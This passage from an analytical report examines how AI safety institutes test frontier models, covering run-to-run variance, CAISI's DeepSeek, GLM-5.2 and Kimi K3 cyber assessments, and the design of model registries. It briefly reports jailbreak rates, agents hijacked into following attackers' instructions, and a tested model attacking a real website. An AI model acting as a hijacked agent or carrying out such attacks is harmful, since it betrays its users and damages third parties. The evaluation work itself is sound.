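The number of attempts matters most for individual tasks. Model E solved 49 per cent of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so for 57 per cent. If two institutes had made one attempt each, they could easily have disagreed about whether a model could do a given task.

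The finding on token limits has aged badly, since the newest models in AISI's later cyber tests kept improving up to 50 million tokens.

### The open questions of February 2026

Network members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of key practices and open questions in February 2026. The Network's July 2026 best-practice guide develops part of this work into detailed advice.

Three institutes have published work on questions in this area, and the AI Security Institute summarises their answers. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. It recommends building realistic environments and measuring both the result and how the system reaches it.

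Canada's AI safety institute wants testers to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but would withhold details of successful jailbreaks and test items about weapons or cyberattacks. Withholding these limits reproduction where it would matter most, unless institutes share the material privately.

When time, computing and staff are short, France's institute advises first identifying the decision that the test will inform and which results would change it. It then recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if something turns up. Two institutes that follow this advice may reasonably run different tests on the same model, because their governments face different decisions.

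The Network has yet to agree on equally detailed practices for agents, which it named as a priority for its next guidance.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI has published comparisons under its own name. On 30 September 2025, it released an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

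CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak and, when used as agents, far easier to hijack into following an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. They also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

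A low price per token, for which DeepSeek is known, does not guarantee a low cost per success. The price of an open-weight model also depends on which company hosts it, so another institute could reach a different cost ranking by choosing another host or set of tasks.

CAISI is not a neutral party in such a comparison, because its mandate includes defending American technology abroad. The evaluation described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the US Commerce Secretary used the evaluation's release to call reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted".

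This could influence what CAISI chooses to measure, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. A test for Chinese party narratives is likely to count more against Chinese models than a test for political distortions from many countries would. The results on public coding benchmarks are less open to this objection because DeepSeek's weights are public, so another institute could run the same benchmarks and check.

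Some of CAISI's later findings were favourable to Chinese developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It found GLM-5.2 as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and as capable in cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It rated the model's safeguards and security as mixed. NIST also lists a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026 and an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

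A favourable rating of a foreign rival's model doesn't rule out bias, because an agency that wants attention for a foreign threat has a reason to rate that model highly. Results from another country's institute are better evidence.

### Has a second institute reproduced any result?

No institute appears to have published an independent rerun of another institute's test on the same model, with both sets of scores side by side.

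CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately, which comes close to a direct comparison. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the model got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. CAISI had rated its cyber ability as similar to that of the newer Opus 4.6. Both may be right, because AISI's result comes from one long attack, and AISI noted that open-weight models trailed by less on its short cyber tasks. The results show that an estimate such as "four months behind" depends heavily on the test. They also suggest that CAISI did not understate this Chinese model's cyber ability.

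UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average and completed it in 1 of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks on exploiting flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.

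Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is fairly weak evidence because the benchmark has only 41 tasks, but the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models is clear. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, partly because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the tests they could run. A single joint assessment also can't show whether the two institutes would have reached the same result separately.

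The February 2025 exercise includes the closest thing to a replication. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings as Singapore but slightly different computing set-ups. In Japan's results, one model resisted about 36 per cent of jailbreak attempts in Japanese (63.7 per cent succeeded). In the joint results, at least one model gave acceptable responses to around 50 per cent of the Japanese jailbreak prompts. If both figures describe the same model, they differ by about 14 points. The difference could come from the computing set-up, the grading or both, since Japan graded its run automatically while people graded Singapore's.

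A proper reproduction would need a rule for how close two scores must be to count as agreement. Suppose two institutes each run the same 156 tasks once, and the model's results vary between runs as much as in the earlier accuracy example (a within-item variance of 0.11). Chance alone would then produce gaps of up to about 7 points in 95 per cent of comparisons:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.11 / 156) = 0.074

With ten runs per task, the margin would shrink to a little over 2 points, and a larger gap would be evidence of a real difference in method. An open-weight model would be easiest to start with, because both institutes could keep an identical copy and neither would need a developer's permission. They could exchange the written procedure but not the scores, grade separately, and publish both results even if the results differed.

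## What model registries record and what the existing ones show

Two institutes can compare their results only if they know they tested the same model. A developer may sell several versions under one name, change a filter overnight, or withdraw a version without announcing it. A model registry could help by giving each model an official entry that everyone can cite. But most of the official lists called AI registries don't have entries for models.

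### Four kinds of list

Suppose a company trains one model and releases three versions of it, and 40 other businesses build products on them. Four different lists could cover this:

- A register of models has one entry for the model, or three if it counts versions separately.
- A register of deployed systems has 40 entries, one for each product.
- A register of developers has one entry, for the company.
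- An evaluator's own record has an entry for each version that the evaluator tested, which may be only one of the three.

An institute planning its next tests would use the register of models, and an official who needs to reach the company behind a model at night would use the register of developers. Someone refused a loan by a program would look for that program in the register of deployed systems. A reader who wants to know which model version a published score belongs to would need the evaluator's record. The Network already asks testers to note the exact model version and settings, but these notes usually stay with the tester unless the report includes them.

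### The 2024 proposal for national registries

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every national government keep a registry of the most advanced models. It argues that governments know far less about these models than about other products that could do serious damage. The EU, for example, requires companies to register a chemical if they make or import more than a tonne of it a year, and the United States keeps registers of medical devices, radioactive sources and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

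Under the proposal, a model would qualify if it met any one of four conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations by a computer chip);
- its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens;
- it uses at least 10¹² parameters (weights) at a time when it runs;
- its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make work in that field easier.

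The researchers chose these figures to exclude every model deployed before 2024 and cover the next generation. They would have preferred to use dangerous abilities as the trigger but thought the available evaluations were not good enough, so they used computing, data and size as proxies that a developer can measure.

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before giving the public access to it. They accept that a model could do harm while its developer is still testing it, but they chose this point because developers train many models they never release, and because figures such as total computing aren't final until training ends. American drug makers have to register earlier, before clinical trials begin, and nuclear plants come under review at the design stage.

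The entry would cover the model's developer, size, computing power, data, general architecture and purpose, whether its weights are public, and how the developer protects it and monitors it after release. It would also include the methods and scores of the developer's own evaluations and the results of any attacks on the safeguards. It would leave out the location of data centres, which could help a saboteur. The registry would not require any particular test, and registration would not act as a licence.

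Only approved officials could read the entries, but the public could look up a model's name to find out whether its developer had registered it.

A developer that failed to register would be fined in proportion to its turnover, but most of the pressure would come from customers, because businesses would be allowed to use a qualifying model only if it was registered. McKernon and colleagues compare this to banks' duty to check who their customers are. The comparison is imperfect because a customer can't tell whether a model missing from the public lookup is illegally unregistered or too small to qualify, since the figures that would settle it are confidential. The researchers expect developers to give their large clients a contractual guarantee. A client would have a claim against the developer if the guarantee turned out to be false, but would still be relying on the developer's word.

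### A sample entry and what happens when the model changes

The table shows part of an entry for an invented model, Heron 2, using the fields in the proposal.

| Field | Entry for Heron 2.0 | Could a test result fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and emergency contact | Heron Labs, with a telephone number | No |
| Model family and version | Heron 2, version 2.0, on the market since 3 March | No, but any test report has to cite it |
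| Training computing | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Active parameters | 8 × 10¹¹ | No |
| Training data | 6 × 10¹³ tokens, mostly web pages and code | No |
| Weights | Not public | No |
| Capability evaluations | Completed a simulated network attack in 4 of 10 runs | Yes |
| Attacks on safeguards | Experts found a universal jailbreak after nine hours | Yes |
| Known risks and remedies | May help with intrusion; filter added | Partly |

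Heron 2.0 qualifies only on computing, because its parameter count and amount of data are below the thresholds. Under the proposal, developers would report their own results, but an institute's results would fit in the same fields.

In May, Heron Labs trains the model further on programming tasks and releases version 2.1. The extra training raises the total computing by 10 per cent, to 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the proposal, a developer submits a full new entry only if a version exceeds the most capable one in its family by a set margin (McKernon and colleagues suggest 20 per cent). Otherwise it reports only the new version's name. The registry would therefore list Heron 2.1 next to Heron 2.0's result of 4 in 10, although the new version may be much better at breaking into networks because of the extra training.

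To guard against this, the proposal would also require a full entry after a jump of 20 per cent on a test of a dangerous ability. But the developer would have to test version 2.1 to discover the jump, and the proposal doesn't require any particular test. The researchers acknowledge that reliable tests of this kind don't yet exist.

A developer could also avoid a full entry by growing a model in small steps. If each version uses 15 per cent more computing than the one before and the registry compares only those two, five steps double the computing without triggering a full entry. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would prevent this. Even without this change, developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, so the figures wouldn't stay wrong indefinitely.

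There are good reasons not to require a new registry entry for every change to a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 began in 2020 as a family of eight models, and by 2024 the name covered at least 50. American drug regulators similarly let makers register different strengths of a medicine together if the active ingredient is the same. But it is easier to reason about the effect of doubling a drug's dose than the effect of giving a model 10 per cent more training.

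Test results for a product can become outdated even when the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI had tested them, so a registry entry based on that test would describe safeguards that no longer existed.

Registries could identify model versions more precisely if developers supplied a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if any weight changes but can't be used to work out the weights. Two institutes with copies of an open-weight model could compare hashes to check that they have the same weights before comparing scores. For a closed model, they would have to trust the developer's hash. The hash would not cover the filters or hidden instructions around the model, so a test result would need to identify those separately, along with the date.

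### China's filings

China has the largest of the registers described here, and it covers services rather than models. It grew out of rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people have to file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). In January 2023, rules on synthetic text, images and voices extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind such services.

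McKernon and colleagues report that an algorithm filing is due within ten days of launch and contains a self-assessment report and basic data, such as the provider's name and the field of use. They describe its main purpose as managing the effect of AI on public opinion, which differs from an institute's purpose. Because the filing requirement reflects that purpose, a small chatbot with a large audience has to file, while a powerful model that a company uses only internally may not have to.

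Under a separate procedure for generative AI services, a provider whose service could influence public opinion files it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If a product only calls a model that someone else has filed, its provider registers with a local office instead. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that products already on the market must prominently display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

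The regulator publishes running totals. The December figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the August figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The February totals are the December totals plus the new entries in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

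| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |

About 45 services a month completed filing in the first eight months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. These figures are cumulative, so they don't show how many of the services are still running. They also don't show how many models there are, because one company may file several services built on the same model.

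The totals are also a poor measure of compliance. Without an independent count of services on the market, no one can tell whether 1,112 is nearly all the services that should have filed or only half. The public display of filing numbers should make such a count easier, since a researcher could sample popular AI products and check how many show a valid number.

An institute could use the displayed names to identify which products rely on a model it has tested, but it would still have to find out which version each product runs. Unless providers file again for every update, the same number will cover versions that behave differently.

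### New York's register of developers

New York State opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. The text published by the New York State Senate assigns registration to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services.

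According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a developer has to register if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting its own later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A start-up that trains an equally large model before it has much revenue doesn't have to register, but it does have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model.

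Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a developer to register its names, its addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a detail changes significantly or the model changes hands. DIGIT will publish the names of the companies that have filed. None of the required information identifies a model or version, or gives a test result, though DIGIT can ask for more than the law lists.

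Developers provide that information under other duties in the Act. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, a large developer must publish a report on its website with the intended uses, the restrictions and the results of its risk assessments. Every three months it must also send DIGIT a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries cover a period that the 2024 proposal leaves out, when a model is in use inside the company but the public can't use it. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing, which suggests that this period matters.

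Anyone who wants the test results for a particular model therefore has to find its developer in the state's list, go to the company's website and work out which report applies to which version. With little effort, DIGIT could make this much easier by publishing a link to each report.

A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is at most 0.07 per cent of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. McKernon and colleagues cite the EU's privacy law as a model for fines, and its maximum of 4 per cent of turnover would be at least $20 million for such a company. But the New York law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and violations of the Act can bring penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A state spokesperson declined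 to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The deadline had not passed by early December, so there was no compliance to measure.

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT will also take reports of suspected incidents from the public and publish a yearly account of what it has learned. Registered developers jointly fund the office, so it depends less on a legislature's annual budget than CAISI does. The payments are compulsory, so a developer can't threaten to withhold them.

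### The European Union's two lists

The EU's AI Act provides for one list of models and one of deployed systems. Article 52 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative. It must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

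Test results are handled separately. Developers have to evaluate models with systemic risk and keep technical documents that include the architecture and number of parameters. Those that signed the Code of Practice also send the EU AI Office a report on each such model. The public list doesn't have to include any of this. The notifications depend on each developer's own calculation of the computing power it used for training, which outsiders can't easily check.

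The other list is a database of high-risk systems, such as those used in education, law enforcement, migration or critical infrastructure. Systems qualify based on their purpose, so a small program that sorts job applications may qualify when a far more capable chatbot does not. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a directory of contacts. That description is slightly too narrow, as the Act also asks for details such as the system's purpose and whether it is still on the market. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it is too early to judge how fully companies will register.

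### The American duty of 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came closest of these schemes to giving a government both test results and model details. Developers had to notify the federal government when training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models with dangerous potential uses, they also had to report their training plans, how they protected training from intruders, who owned the weights, and the results of relevant red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and including plans for the next six months.

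Under the duty, officials would have learned about a model before it was finished, when an institute needs to start preparing tests. But the duty left little evidence of how well such reporting works. McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no existing model had reached the threshold, and President Trump revoked the order four months later.

### Registers of algorithms that governments use

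Some governments keep registers of the software they use. New York City's register, which is separate from the state's, began with a mayoral order in 2019. City agencies report tools that rely on complex data analysis, support agency decisions and have a material effect on the public. Each entry originally gave the agency, the tool's name, purpose and function, and the date the agency started using it. The city later added details including the type of model, its training data and whether it stores identifying information. Amsterdam and Helsinki have similar registers.

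These lists can be hard to complete, even though the government is reporting on itself. An agency has to recognise that a product it bought years ago counts as an algorithm, and the tool it would least like to discuss is also the easiest to leave out. Readers can't identify the omissions from the register alone.

Researchers can estimate how complete a register is by checking it against a second list. Suppose they search contracts and news reports and find 40 tools that a city's agencies use, 24 of which are in the register. The register then seems to be about 60 per cent complete, with a 95 per cent interval from 43 to 75 per cent. If it has 90 entries, the true number of tools is probably around 150. The estimate assumes that tools found this way are no more likely to be registered than others. If well-known tools are more likely to be in both lists, the register is less complete than estimated.

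The same method would work for New York State's developers or China's services, and without such a check, a long register shows only that many people have filed.

### Does any national institute run a model registry?

The table lists who runs each register and what it does with test results.

| Register | Run by | Each entry is for | Where test results go |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI filings | The internet regulator and its local offices | A service or application | Security assessments go to the regulator |
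| New York State | A financial regulator's AI office | A developer | The developer's own website |
| EU list under Article 52 | The European Commission | A model | Separate documents and reports |
| EU high-risk database | The European Commission | A deployed system | Separate safety documents |
| US reporting duty, revoked | The federal government | A model in training | The report itself |
| New York City | The city government | A tool that an agency uses | Not among the listed fields |

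The EU AI Office is the only institute covered here that belongs to a body with a legal duty to list models, the European Commission. This list could be counted as an institute's registry, but the Commission has the duty as a regulator and would have it even if the AI Office tested no models.

None of the other registers belongs to a national institute, but an institute could still run one. The table covers only a few jurisdictions, and the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere may have their own arrangements. An institute could also keep a confidential list of models, including ones developers have disclosed privately, and have good reason not to mention it.

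Such registries are likely to be rare, however, because a registry that is meant to be complete needs a duty to register and a penalty for companies that don't. AISI and CAISI can impose neither, so they can record what they have tested but can't require a company to tell them what it has built.

Both publish part of their record as reports on particular models. The leaderboard of NIST's AITE programme is closer to a registry because it lists government test results for named models, but it will include only models that developers choose to submit.

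### What a registry would add to testing

Institutes know how many tests they have carried out but not how many models need testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but without a list of the models that qualified, outsiders cannot tell whether these covered most of them or a small fraction. A registry would show how many models qualified and, more usefully, which ones nobody had tested.

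A registry could also help an institute plan its testing, if developers have to file early enough. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer could register a model the day before release and still comply, which would be too late for even the lightest of AISI's three tiers of testing. Requiring 30 days' notice, to match the voluntary American scheme, would leave time for the first two tiers.

Registries provide limited help in tracing incidents. When a model tested by Irregular attacked a real website in 2026, the website's owner could have seen where the connections came from but probably not which model was making them. Once somebody has identified the developer, officials can use a registry to find out whom to call. China's display rule is more helpful to ordinary users, who can name the underlying model when they complain about a product.

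McKernon and colleagues also argue that governments would learn about AI by running a registry themselves, so they advise against outsourcing it. This is plausible if the office checks the entries and asks questions about them, but it will learn much less if it only stores the forms.

### Objections and replies

The most common triggers are thresholds for training computing, which become outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every eight months, then after three years a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 4.4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. These thresholds also don't account for the ability a model gains after training from larger token budgets and better scaffolds.

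McKernon and colleagues reply that governments should revise the thresholds regularly and replace them with tests of ability once those are good enough. But lower thresholds would also catch many older models that are no longer remarkable, and officials would have to search through them to find the ones that matter. The drawback of a trigger based on ability is that someone has to test a model to find out whether it belongs in the registry. A sensible compromise would be a fairly low computing threshold with a very short form, and a longer form for models that do well on an inexpensive first test.

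Open-weight models are harder for a registry to cover. The original developer can register them like any other model, but anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them and share the result. A registry can't list thousands of variants, and people who remove safeguards for criminal purposes won't register theirs. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to record how open each model is, so that governments can set stricter rules before release, when rules can still make a difference. An entry for the original model would at least let an institute warn that the model's safeguards are easy to remove, and that warning would apply to the variants too.

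A detailed registry would also be a target for theft, because it would put several companies' designs, security measures and weaknesses in one place. Governments don't always protect such data well. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. New York avoids most of this risk by collecting little more than names, owners and contacts, but that also makes its list of little use to testers.

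The registry doesn't need to hold the most sensitive material. For each test, it could record the model version, the date, the type of test, who carried it out and whom to ask for the results. An institute would keep the details of a jailbreak on its own systems, where it has to protect them anyway. Someone who broke into the registry would learn that a weakness had been found in a particular model, but not how to exploit it.

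The most serious objection for institutes is that filing could replace testing. A form is cheaper than an evaluation, and a minister can point to a full registry as evidence that the government is in control. McKernon and colleagues recommend letting registered developers display an official mark, which customers could easily take to mean that the model is safe. The researchers also warn against tests that create false confidence, citing the American aviation regulator, which let manufacturers certify parts of their own aircraft. Investigators later blamed failures at Boeing partly on shortcomings in that certification.

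When New York opened its registration portal, it also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. The centre starts with $55 million in donations and capital, which is more than five times what CAISI receives in a year but is not an annual budget. It can test unreleased models only if it gets access to them, which registration does not provide.

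A registry can also be designed to show which models lack independent tests. Each entry could include a public field for these tests, with "none" as a permitted answer. Developers would then have a reason to invite an institute to test their models, and institutes with limited time could see which models to test first.
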